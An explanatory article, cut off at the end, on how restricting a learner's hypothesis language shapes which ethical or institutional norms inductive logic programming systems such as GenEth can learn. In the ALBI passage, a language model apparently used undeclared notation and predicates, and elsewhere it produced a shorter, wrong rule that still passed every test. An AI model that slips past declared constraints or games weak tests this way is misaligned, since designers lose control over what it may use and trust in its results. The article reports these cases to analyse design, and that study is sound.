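# How restricting the hypothesis language shapes which norms a learner can acquire

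## Hypothesis languages and what they rule out

In machine learning, a hypothesis language is the vocabulary and grammar a learning system can use to express what it has learned. A spam filter's language might allow only a list of words with a weight for each, while another system's might allow short computer programs. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses expressible in the language, and learning is a search through that space for one that fits the examples.

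A norm here is a rule that sorts behaviour into permitted, forbidden or required, or that ranks one action above another. Researchers have built systems that learn norms from experts' verdicts on cases, from watching what people do, and from people's choices between two chatbot answers. All of these systems have a hypothesis language, even where nobody thought of it as one, and they cannot learn a norm outside that language however many examples they see. A designer could deliberately choose a language that cannot express the bad norms. But this restriction can also exclude the right norm, and the learner will then settle on a different one.

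### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a hypothesis language that rules nothing out makes learning useless. For example, if every action is described by three yes-or-no properties (whether it harms someone, whether that person consented, and whether the matter is urgent), there are eight kinds of action and 2⁸ = 256 possible norms for sorting them into forbidden and permitted. If a learner considers all 256 norms and is shown the correct verdict on five of the kinds, eight norms still fit. For each of the three kinds it has not seen, four of those norms forbid the action and four permit it, so the examples give the learner no reason to choose either verdict.

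Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, use "bias" for anything that influences how a learner generalises from its examples, and write that a learner without bias does no better than random guessing on new cases. They describe two ways that programmers of the time had built in bias. Mitchell's earlier program used a description language that could not express some concepts. Ryszard Michalski had the user supply rules for preferring one description to another, rather than restricting the language.

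Language bias restricts which hypotheses the learner can state at all, while preference bias ranks the hypotheses it can state, for example by favoring the shortest. A learner that prefers short rules will adopt a long one once no short one fits the evidence, but a learner whose language has no long rules never will. Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on an early algorithm that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples, states that a pure language restriction assumes the target concept is in the hypothesis space. If the correct norm lies outside that space, the hypothesis space is misspecified.

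### One norm in inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning in which the hypothesis language is easiest to see, because the designer writes it explicitly. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes an ILP task as three sets: background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The learner looks for a hypothesis, a set of logical rules, that together with the background knowledge implies as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

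To learn a norm this way, the learner treats forbidden actions as positive examples and permitted ones as negative examples. The background knowledge records which predicates (named properties or relations) hold of each action.

| Action | harms | consented | urgent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault in the street | yes | no | no | forbidden |
| Emergency operation, patient agreed | yes | yes | yes | permitted |
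| Whistling in the street | no | no | no | permitted |
| Tattoo, customer agreed | yes | yes | no | permitted |

Suppose the correct norm is that harm without consent is forbidden. In the notation of logic programs it reads:

```
forbidden(A) :- harms(A), not consented(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". A hypothesis with several rules forbids an action if any of them does. Cropper and Dumančić explain that ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the background knowledge doesn't establish as true as false. So `not consented(A)` holds whenever consent isn't recorded, even if the person agreed.

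The designer sets the language with mode declarations, which list the predicates that may appear in a rule's conclusion (`modeh`) or in its conditions (`modeb`):

```
modeh(1, forbidden(+action)).
modeb(1, harms(+action)).
modeb(1, consented(+action)).
modeb(1, urgent(+action)).
```

The number caps how often the predicate may appear in one rule. The entry `+action` requires the argument to be an action that the rule has already mentioned. Further settings limit the length of a rule and decide whether conditions may carry a `not`. (Some systems use metarules instead, templates that fix the shape of a rule and leave the predicates open.)

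If each rule can have at most two conditions, each plain or negated, the language has 19 rules. One has no conditions and forbids everything, six have one condition, and twelve have two, since there are three pairs of predicates and four ways to place the negations in each pair. Deleting the line for `consented` leaves nine rules (1 + 4 + 4), and "harm without consent is forbidden" is not among them. The assault and the tattoo now have the same description, harmful and not urgent, so any rule that forbids one also forbids the other. Allowing longer rules or more of them wouldn't help. The learner has to either forbid the tattoo along with the assault or permit both.

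How much error this causes depends on the mix of cases. Suppose one action in five does harm with consent and one in five does harm without it, and that harmful actions split evenly in this way among both urgent and non-urgent actions. Then every hypothesis in the reduced language is wrong on at least 20% of actions, however much training the learner gets.

Barring negated conditions also loses this norm, even if the predicate `consented` stays in the language. ILASP, an ILP system that can learn rules with exceptions, has a switch called `positive` that bars them to make the search smaller. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in work on the Italian criminal code. With the switch on for all three conditions, seven rules remain, and none expresses the consent norm. Many legal norms have this shape. The hand-written rule for snatch theft in *XAI-LAW*, for example,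 has an exception for violence against the person, which turns the offence into robbery. The first version of Popper, an ILP system introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020), had no negated conditions, so a designer would have had to supply a separate predicate such as `lacks_consent`. Capping rules at one condition, another setting that engineers change to make a program run faster, also leaves seven rules and loses the norm.

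Experts used to write mode declarations by hand. Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, use language models instead. One model reads a small sample of the training texts and proposes predicates, their argument types and limits on rule length. Another criticises the proposal for missing or redundant concepts, for up to five rounds, and then a conventional ILP solver learns the rules. On two artificial tasks, with a tenth of the training labels flipped, the learned rules classified between 77% and 88% of test cases correctly. But if consent makes no difference in any of the sampled texts, the models are unlikely to propose a predicate for it, so whether a norm involving consent can be learned depends on which texts are sampled.

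A declaration also restricts a learner only if something enforces it. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the rules, put the mode declarations in its prompt, and tested each proposal by running it against the examples. On one task, about arrangements of pieces, a proposal passed even though it used an inequality condition that the declarations did not include. GPT 5.4 Pro wrote rules in an undeclared list notation on nine of ten program-writing tasks. The extra freedom helped in these experiments, since with the inequality the model reached a solution in 4 rounds, while Popper took 26. But if a designer had left a predicate out deliberately, the same freedom would let the model use it anyway. A simple filter on the text of each rule would prevent this, so it is a flaw in one design and not an argument against restriction in general.

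### How many examples a restriction saves

The standard argument for a small hypothesis space is that it needs less data. For a finite space *H*, the usual bound on the number of examples *m* is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where ε is the error rate the designer will tolerate and δ is the chance of ending up above it. University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) sketches the proof. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis gets *m* random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*|e^(−εm). Require that to be no more than δ, solve for *m*, and the bound follows.

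The theorem assumes that the correct norm is in the hypothesis space. *Lecture-06*, from the Indian Institute of Science, includes this condition in its statement of the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the learner will later face.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound gives these figures for the consent language and for a larger one with 20 predicates and up to three conditions per rule:

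| Language | Possible rules | Examples if the norm is one rule | Examples if it may be any set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| `harms`, `urgent` | 9 | 52 | 93 |
| `harms`, `urgent`, `consented` | 19 | 60 | 162 |
| 20 predicates, up to three conditions | 9,921 | 122 | about 68,800 |

In the single-rule column, deleting `consented` reduces the number of examples needed by eight, which is too few to justify losing a norm. Even the language with 9,921 rules needs only about twice as many examples as the one with 19, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the size of the space. In the last column, the space contains every set that can be formed from *n* rules. It has 2ⁿ members, so its logarithm grows in proportion to *n*, and a smaller vocabulary greatly reduces the number of examples needed.

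*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) counts at least 3,183,545 possible rules from just eight predicates about lists and numbers, with at most four literals (the atomic statements that make up a rule) and four variables. At the same ε and δ, a learner that must choose a single rule from this set needs about 180 examples, while one that can combine the rules freely needs about 22 million.

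The large numbers are somewhat inflated, because many sets of rules express the same norm. Two predicates distinguish only four kinds of action, which allow 16 norms, so many of the 512 sets that can be formed from nine rules are equivalent. Counting norms instead of rule sets lowers the figure of 93 examples to 58. Cropper and colleagues use such redundancy to speed up learning. Their program removes rules that can't belong to a best hypothesis, such as those that require a number to be both odd and even, and in one case this cut learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. Removing such rules should not rule out any norms. However, the program uses the background knowledge to decide which rules to remove. If that knowledge is a record of past cases in which no urgent action happened to have consent, the program could treat the combination as impossible.

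A preference for some hypotheses over others can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs, without excluding any hypothesis. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, studied rules that join several conditions by "and". If the correct rule is short, a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of available attributes. Such a learner never outputs anything longer than the correct rule, so only the short hypotheses count towards the size of the space. The same reasoning applies to the 20-predicate language. If the correct norm takes two rules, and the learner prefers the fewest rules, the relevant space has about 49 million members and the bound falls from 68,800 examples to 208. Haussler also proved that finding the shortest consistent rule is NP-hard, which in practice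 means slow on large problems, and proposed a greedy approximation that needs somewhat more examples.

The statistical case for excluding norms outright is weaker than it first appears from the table, because when the correct norm is simple, a preference for simple norms achieves most of the same saving. A language restriction also makes the search smaller and, if it is enforced, guarantees that the learner will never produce some norms.

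When the correct norm is outside the space, there may be no hypothesis that fits every example, and the bound no longer guarantees a good one. The University of Illinois notes give a replacement, *m* ≥ (1/2ε²)(ln|*H*| + ln(2/δ)). For the nine-rule language, this requires 295 examples instead of 52, and it guarantees only that each rule's error rate on the examples is within 0.1 of its true error rate. In the mix of cases described earlier, the best rule would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

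### Three ways to learn the wrong norm

**The norm cannot be stated.** If the nine-rule learner is given all four actions in the table of cases, no rule fits, because the assault and the tattoo share a description but differ in verdict. Utgoff and Mitchell treat this as proof that the language is inappropriate, as long as the trainer's labels are correct. Their example is a program learning when to apply a method of integration. Its language had terms for integers and real numbers but not for odd integers, so no description could cover the fifth and seventh powers of the cosine while excluding a negative example. One repair is to add "five or seven" to the language. A better one is to add "odd integer", which they derive by analysing why the method works. A norm learner has the same choice between listing tattoos as an exception and acquiring the concept of consent.

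This alarm only works for a learner that requires a perfect fit. Many learners tolerate some wrong labels, as the solver in Yang and colleagues' pipeline does, and such a learner may treat the tattoo case as a labelling mistake and return a rule anyway. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for missing vocabulary differently. It starts searches from a few sample examples, and if every search ends in a rule that covers only its own starting example, it has language models invent new predicates, which it checks by running them on examples. In an experiment with nine poker hands disguised as descriptions of trains, a standard ILP system learned none of the nine concepts from the basic predicates when the cards had no fixed positions. With the invented predicates, it found the correct rule in 80% of trials. The initial check detects a language in which nothing generalises, but it would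 miss the loss of `consented`, because rules about harm and urgency still cover many cases.

**A stand-in fits.** Take the tattoo away and leave the nine-rule learner with three examples. Exactly one rule now fits:

```
forbidden(A) :- harms(A), not urgent(A).
```

In these cases urgency coincides with consent, so the learner can use it in place of consent. The learned norm then forbids tattoos and permits taking blood from an unwilling donor in an emergency. The sample bound does not limit the error once the system meets a different mix of cases. Even if the mix stays the same, ε = 0.1 allows a norm that is wrong about every tattoo, as long as the actions it gets wrong make up less than a tenth of the total.

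**Several norms fit.** With `consented` restored and the same three examples, two of the 19 rules fit, the correct one and the stand-in. Both have two conditions, so preferring the shortest rule doesn't separate them, and the outcome may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program tries its predicates. Adding the tattoo to the examples leaves only the correct rule.

A preference for shorter hypotheses can also settle a tie wrongly. Benterki and colleagues report a program analysis task with no negative examples, in which GPT 5.4 Pro was asked to simplify a correct rule and produced a shorter one that was wrong but still passed every test. The vocabulary also affects which hypothesis is shortest. *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hunter, 2021) gives the example of learning to recognise palindromes. The learner needs three rules if it has only basic list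 operations, but a single rule with one condition is enough if the background knowledge includes a predicate for reversing a list. Adding that predicate changes which hypothesis is shortest without making anything new expressible. Similarly, a designer who defined a predicate `wrongs(A)` as harm without consent would tip the tie towards the correct norm without excluding any hypotheses.

More varied examples resolve a tie. They can also expose a stand-in by including cases it doesn't fit, but the learner can't replace it with the right norm without new vocabulary. Telling the two problems apart beforehand is hard because both produce rules that fit the existing examples perfectly. A designer can ask the learner to list every rule that fits. With the full language, the list has two rules, which warns the designer of a tie, but with `consented` deleted it has only one, so the designer gets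 no warning of the stand-in.

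## Ethical principles learned from expert cases: GenEth

From the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built several systems that learn a norm from ethicists' verdicts on cases. The systems use inductive logic programming, with numerical scores instead of the yes-or-no predicates in the consent example. Although they are old by the standards of machine learning, their hypothesis language is small enough to write out in full, and the Andersons published both the training cases and the learned principles, so anyone can work out how the language shaped the result.

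Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) took their ethics from W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, they tried to learn how to decide this from cases on which ethicists agree.

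Their program, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions, on a scale from −2 (serious violation) to +2, for how well they prevent harm, provide benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. It had four training cases:

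| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief for the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, believing the cancer is gone | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

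The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, since the harm and the benefit at stake can each be none, some or a lot, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. MedEthEx learned from the four cases and their reverses that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a large benefit. This principle also gave the correct verdict in the other 14 cases.

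### A language of lower bounds

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to any dilemma between two actions. An ethicist names the features that matter, and each feature gives rise to a duty to maximise or minimise it. In their main example, a car's automated system must decide whether to take control from the human driver. It has duties to prevent collisions (meaning damage to vehicles), stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent harm to people. A case is a tuple of five differences, in that order, again with the worse action's scores subtracted from the better action's:

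| Case | Situation | Better action | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | leave control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Driver weaves in and out of the lane for no visible reason | take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
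| 5 | Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit without excuse | take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | Driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

A principle is a set of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for some or all of the differences. If Δdᵢ is the difference on duty *i* and *v*ᵢⱼ is the minimum that clause *j* sets for it, the principle ranks action *a*₁ above action *a*₂ when

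$$\bigvee_{j}\;\bigwedge_{i}\;\left(\Delta d_i \ge v_{ij}\right)$$

In words, at least one clause must have all its minimums met. The grammar has no upper bounds, and it has no way of adding the difference on one duty to the difference on another. From the six cases GenEth learned this principle, in which `harm` stands for preventing harm, so that higher is better:

```
lane >= 1
or collision >= 1
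or harm >= 1
or (speed >= 1 and harm >= -1)
or (lane >= -1 and autonomy >= -1 and speed >= -1 and harm >= -1)
```

### How the principle and its vocabulary grow

GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so the principle accepts any pair of actions in either order. It then raises the minimums until the principle rejects every negative case (a training case with its two actions swapped). If the principle now also rejects a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to cover it.

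When the ethicist enters Case 1, the language has only three features (collision, lane and autonomy), and the differences run from −2 to 2. The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and its reverse is (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough to separate them, so the whole principle is `autonomy >= -1`. This principle fails on Case 2, where the better action has an autonomy difference of −2. GenEth adds `lane >= -1` to the existing clause to exclude the reverse of Case 2, and adds a new clause, `lane >= 1`, to cover Case 2 itself.

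In Case 3, the ethicist adds speed and harm prevention to the vocabulary. The principle already gives the right verdict, so it doesn't change. Case 4 needs no new features, but the ethicist widens the range of scores for collision and harm from ±1 to ±2. GenEth then adds a clause for collisions and sets a minimum of −3 on harm in the oldest clause. The remaining cases lead to the five clauses above.

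The Andersons let the vocabulary grow mainly to resolve contradictions. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they explain that two dilemmas may have the same profile even though ethicists give them different verdicts. If both verdicts are right, either a relevant feature is missing or the scores are too coarse. GenEth can detect the contradiction, but the ethicist must supply the missing distinction.

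In the published walk-through the ethicist enlarges the language before any clash occurs, but the driving cases produce one if the language starts out smaller. Remove harm prevention and limit speed scores to ±1. Case 3 becomes (0, 0, 2, −2) and Case 5 becomes (0, 0, −2, 2), its exact reverse. No principle can accept both and reject their reverses. The ethicist could widen the speed scores to ±2 or add harm prevention. Either would remove the contradiction, but they lead to opposite verdicts on two situations outside the training set:

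| Repair | Slight speeding, no excuse | Great speeding, to a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the speed scores | leave control | take control |
| Add harm prevention | take control | leave control |

These verdicts don't depend on how GenEth searches. Widening only the speed scores gives great speeding to a hospital the same profile as Case 5, so any principle that fits Case 5 favors taking control. Adding only harm prevention gives it the same profile as Case 3. The published language includes both changes, and the published principle gives the verdict in the bottom row.

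This is the signal of an inappropriate language that Utgoff and Mitchell described, and here an ethicist is available to respond to it. As before, a stand-in goes unnoticed until somebody enters two cases that clash. The growth also affects only the features and their ranges, so every principle will still be a set of lower bounds, however many cases the ethicist enters.

### Two norms from the same six cases

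In a simpler language, each duty would have a weight, and the preferable action would be the one whose differences have a positive weighted sum. The weights (1, 2, 1, 1, 2), listed in the table's order of duties, fit all six driving cases, giving totals of 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2.

Now suppose a cyclist has fallen in the lane ahead. The car can stay in its lane and hit the cyclist, or cross into an empty lane and miss. Compared with crossing, staying does better on lane-keeping by 2 and worse on harm prevention by 4, which gives (0, 2, 0, 0, −4). The weighted total is 4 − 8 = −4, so the linear rule rejects staying. GenEth's published principle accepts it, because `lane >= 1` is a complete clause with no condition about harm. It also accepts the reverse, (0, −2, 0, 0, 4), through the clause `harm >= 1`. It therefore ranks each action above the other. (The Andersons don't discuss this case. The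 result is a calculation from the principle they published.)

A later paper, *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), treats such a pair of actions as a tie, with no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. Another, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), lets a system choose any of the actions that come out equally preferable. These rules would allow the car to hit the cyclist.

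Ordinary dilemmas can produce ties too. Suppose two actions differ only in that the first prevents a serious collision, a difference of (4, 0, 0, 0, 0). The collision clause ranks the first action above the second. But the reverse difference, (−4, 0, 0, 0, 0), satisfies the last clause, which sets no minimum for collisions, so the principle also ranks allowing the collision above preventing it. With the score ranges that the six cases use, there are 18,225 possible tuples of differences, and on 12,995 of them (71%) the published principle ranks each action above the other. Real driving situations won't be spread evenly over the tuples, so a car wouldn't necessarily face a tie 71% of the time, but that is still far too many ties for a rule meant to settle conflicts between duties.

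The ties also prevent the principle from sorting actions into ordered groups of equally preferable actions, as Anderson and Anderson intend. If three actions differ only in their autonomy scores of −1, 0 and 1, the published principle ties the action scoring 0 with both of the others, yet ranks the action scoring 1 strictly above the one scoring −1. No ordered grouping can match this, because the ties would put all three actions in the same group.

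A linear hypothesis language can't produce a rule that ranks each of two actions above the other, whatever the data. Its rules are weighted sums, and swapping the two actions flips the sign of the total. Each action also has its own total, so the ranking is always consistent.

GenEth's language can still express the linear norm. With whole-number scores in a fixed range, one can write a separate clause for every tuple that the linear rule accepts, using the tuple's own values as the minimums. Because the weights are positive, any tuple that meets those minimums also has a positive total. The resulting principle would be very long. GenEth doesn't select it because it searches for the most general principle that fits the cases and raises a minimum only when a negative case requires it. The ties therefore come from a preference bias, with too few cases to correct it.

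Adding cases helps, as the Andersons say it should. If an ethicist enters the cyclist case with the verdict that the car should cross the line, GenEth must tighten the lane clause, and the smallest change that works is to add `harm >= -3`. That settles this case, but the tie remains when the harm difference is −3 instead of −4. For principles of up to five clauses, the sample bound from the previous section requires about 470 randomly drawn cases at the same ε and δ, and GenEth had six. An ethicist who picks informative cases can manage with fewer, but would have to think of the cyclist case. MedEthEx has only 18 possible cases, so someone could check them all.

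The linear learner can also get the cyclist case wrong. The weights (1, 5, 1, 1, 2) also fit all six training cases, but they give staying in the lane a total of 10 − 8 = 2, so the car hits the cyclist. The designer gets no warning of this error, but can find GenEth's ties by testing each pair of actions in both orders. Restricting the language to weights therefore ensures a definite ranking, but that ranking may be wrong.

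### Whether weights are enough

Anderson and Anderson write that they chose inductive logic programming partly because they had formally proved that linear weights can't capture the relations between duties. This is false for the driving cases, which the weights above fit, but the four MedEthEx training cases are enough to show that it is true for MedEthEx.

Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights on harm prevention, benefit and autonomy. The refusal of symptom relief requires 2*a* > 2*b*, and the refusal of surgery requires 4*b* > 2*a*, so 2*b* > *a* > *b*, and both *a* and *b* must be positive. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*), and the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *b* > *a*, so 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive. Therefore no weights fit all four cases, even if negative weights are allowed.

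However, the proof depends on the scale. MedEthEx scores accepting a fully autonomous refusal at +2 and accepting a less autonomous one at +1, although in the ethicists' verdicts full autonomy outweighs everything else. Raising the +2 to +8 makes the autonomy difference in the antibiotic case 9 instead of 3, and the weights (4, 2, 3) then reproduce the correct verdict in all 18 cases. The norms a linear language can express therefore depend on how the ethicist assigns the numbers. Lower bounds are less sensitive to the scale, because a clause uses only the order of the differences on each duty, not their relative size.

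The Andersons also compared GenEth with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of tests on their features. They report that a tree learned from the driving cases covers fewer untested cases than GenEth's principle and is harder to read. The principle's readability is an advantage, but its wider coverage is a doubtful one because so much of it consists of accepting both an action and its reverse.

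### What lower bounds exclude

If a pair of actions satisfies a clause, increasing any of the differences leaves the clause satisfied. So GenEth can't learn any norm under which fulfilling a duty more makes an action worse. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference. A designer might want this restriction, because once the language contains a duty to prevent harm, no set of verdicts, however mistaken, could teach GenEth to rank an action strictly higher for preventing less harm, other things being equal.

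The guarantee requires each duty to have the right direction, either maximising or minimising its feature. GenEth's stated rule is to infer a duty to maximise a feature when the better action has it, and a duty to minimise it when the worse action has it. The hospital case introduces speed into the language, and the worse action in that case keeps to the speed limit, so applying the rule mechanically would have produced a duty to break the limit. The walk-through instead lists a duty to keep to it, presumably because the ethicist chose the direction. Case 5 would have exposed the wrong duty, because speed and autonomy would both have counted against the correct verdict, and no clause could have accepted that verdict without also accepting its reverse.

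Some philosophers deny that features have a fixed direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes absolute principles, on which every broken promise is wrong, from contributory ones, on which breaking a promise always counts against an action but a kind intention may count in its favour. Ross's and GenEth's duties are both contributory. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects contributory principles too. Levine's *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* quotes his view that "every consideration is capable of having its practical polarity reversed" by a change of context.

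Pleasure is a standard example of a consideration that can count for an action in one case and against it in another. An audience's enjoyment is a reason to hold a concert. But suppose ethicists approve of a just punishment when nobody enjoys watching it and disapprove when a crowd does. With the duties ordered (pleasure, justice), the approved punishment is (0, 2) and the disapproved one is (2, 2). Any clause that accepts the approved punishment also accepts the disapproved one. A duty to minimise pleasure would classify both punishments correctly, but it would count the audience's enjoyment against holding the concert.

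The Andersons' reply is part of their answer to a more technical criticism, that a system like GenEth must describe everything by a fixed set of attributes and express its rules as functions of them. They answer that GenEth's set isn't fixed, because features are added or removed as the cases require, and that ethical principles do seem to be expressible as functions of such features. Other factors, such as time and probability, affect the *value* of a feature, and the Andersons assign these to a separate part of the system. In the punishment example, the ethicist could replace pleasure with two features, innocent enjoyment and enjoyment of suffering, each of which always counts the same way.

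That works for the example, but it moves the sensitivity to context out of the learned norm and into the scoring. MedEthEx already does this. Its autonomy score depends on whether the patient understands the situation and is free of pressure, fear and depression, which a person has to judge before the program receives any numbers. A particularist can reply that this judgment was the hard part. How much the objection matters probably depends on the domain. In assisted driving an ethicist might need to split only a few features, while a system meant to learn ethics in general might always need more splits.

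Marcello Guarini's *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006) tried a language without this restriction. Guarini trained a small neural network to classify acts of killing and of letting die as acceptable or not, given their motives and consequences. Such a network can count the same feature for one act and against another. It gave plausible answers on new cases, but Guarini concluded that moral reasoning still needs principles, particularly for revising earlier judgments. Guarini's later paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, questions Dancy's view on logical and empirical grounds.

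### The evaluation and later systems

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because 60% of the questions came from the training cases. A GenEth principle fits those cases by construction, so agreement on them shows that ethicists agree with one another, not that GenEth generalises well. The paper doesn't give separate agreement rates for training and new cases. One of the five ethicists also belonged to the project and agreed with every answer, while the other four agreed in 95 of their 112 responses, or 85%. Only two driving questions were new, one about mild speeding and one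 about braking for a hay bale with no mention of a vehicle behind. Neither involves a conflict between lane-keeping and harm to a person, so the test was unlikely to reveal the ties.

The Andersons later used such principles in robots. Their 2015 paper describes a prototype in which a Nao, a small humanoid robot, used a learned principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify someone of a refusal. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated and a physical robot for elderly care. Awad and colleagues kept the clause language but learned from the public's answers instead of ethicists' judgments. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare.

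METHAD, a later advisory system for medical ethics, expresses its norm in a different language, as a network of nodes joined by positive or negative connections of varying strength. The nodes influence one another over several steps to produce a recommendation. Its developers fitted the connections with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random guesses and repeatedly generates new ones from those that come closest to the ethicists' answers.

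## Institutional rules learned by inductive logic programming

The Andersons' systems compare two actions available to someone at one moment. Institutions such as libraries, markets and computer networks also need rules that make what a member may do depend on what has already happened, and designers often get these rules wrong at first. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) uses inductive logic programming to repair such rules from a designer's examples. In its case study the correct norm depends on a single predicate, so it is easy to work out what the learner would do without that predicate.

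### A file-sharing institution

Each member of the institution holds blocks of a larger file. After downloading a block, a member must share one before downloading another, except that VIP members may download freely. Breaking this rule is a violation, which counts as misuse and ends the member's power to download.

The program represents all of this as logical facts. A permission, such as `perm(myDownload(alice,x4))`, holds at the times when Alice may download block x4. A power determines whether a request counts as a download at all. Members with power but no permission can download and thereby commit a violation, while a request from a member without power has no effect in the institution. An obligation requires some event to happen. The program records a violation when a forbidden event occurs or an obligation goes unfulfilled. (The file-sharing rules contain no obligations, because they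 handle the duty to share by withdrawing permission.)

As in the consent example, `not` means "cannot be shown", so `not isVIP(alice)` is true unless the program shows that Alice is a VIP. Permissions work the same way, so a download is a violation unless the program shows that it is permitted.

The designer starts with six rules, two of which are wrong:

```
% rule 4: downloading ends the permission to download
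terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).

% rule 5: a request counts as a download
occurred(myDownload(X,B),I) :-
    occurred(download(Y,Y,B),I), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),I).
```

`I` stands for a moment in time. Rule 4 has no exception for VIPs. Rule 5 has a typing error and should say `download(X,Y,B)`, in which X downloads from Y, instead of `download(Y,Y,B)`, in which members download from themselves. Another rule correctly restores permission to anyone who shares a block.

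### Two use cases and two repairs

The designer describes the intended behaviour in a use case, which consists of a series of events and an expected outcome:

| Time | Event | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice downloads x3 from Bob | no violation |
| 2 | Charlie downloads x3 from Bob | no violation |
| 3 | Bob downloads x1 from Alice | no violation |
| 4 | Charlie downloads x1 from Alice | no violation, because Charlie is a VIP |
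| 5 | Alice downloads x5 from Charlie | no violation |
| 6 | Alice downloads x4 from Bob | violation, because she hasn't shared since time 5 |

The original rules fail this test. Because of the typing error, no request ever counts as a download, so the violation at time 6 never occurs.

To repair the rules, the system first gives each condition a switch that can turn it off and adds an extra condition, `not exception(...)`, to each rule. The learner can then delete a condition by learning a fact, or add an exception by learning a rule that defines one. Afterwards, the system translates the result back into ordinary rules. It looks for a minimal revision, the one with the fewest edits. An edit deletes a rule, adds a fact, or adds or deletes one condition.

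The first repair added `not isVIP(X)` to rule 4, which was right. But it also deleted the faulty condition from rule 5 without replacing it:

```
occurred(myDownload(X,B),I) :-
    holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),I).
```

Under this rule, every member counts as downloading every block whenever someone holds it. Alice therefore commits violations at time 2 by downloading x3 and x4, although she does nothing then. The repair passed because the expected outcome ruled out violations only for particular downloads. Before time 6, these were Alice's first download, downloads by members who had just shared a block, and Charlie's.

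The preference for small revisions also contributed. Both repairs satisfy the use case, but the faulty one takes two edits and the correct one takes three, because rule 5 needs a new condition as well as a deletion. The learner therefore selected the faulty repair.

The designer can ask for a list of all the violations that a repair produces, which exposes the problem. In the second version of the use case, Alice's download at time 6 is the only violation of any kind, and it is also the only misuse. From this the learner produced the correct rules in 23 seconds on a desktop computer:

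```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    not isVIP(X), occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).

occurred(myDownload(X,B),I) :-
    occurred(download(X,Y,B),I), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),I).

occurred(misuse(X),I) :-
    occurred(viol(myDownload(X,B)),I).
```

The last rule is new. The original program had a penalty for misuse but no rule for when misuse occurs.

### The same case without the VIP predicate

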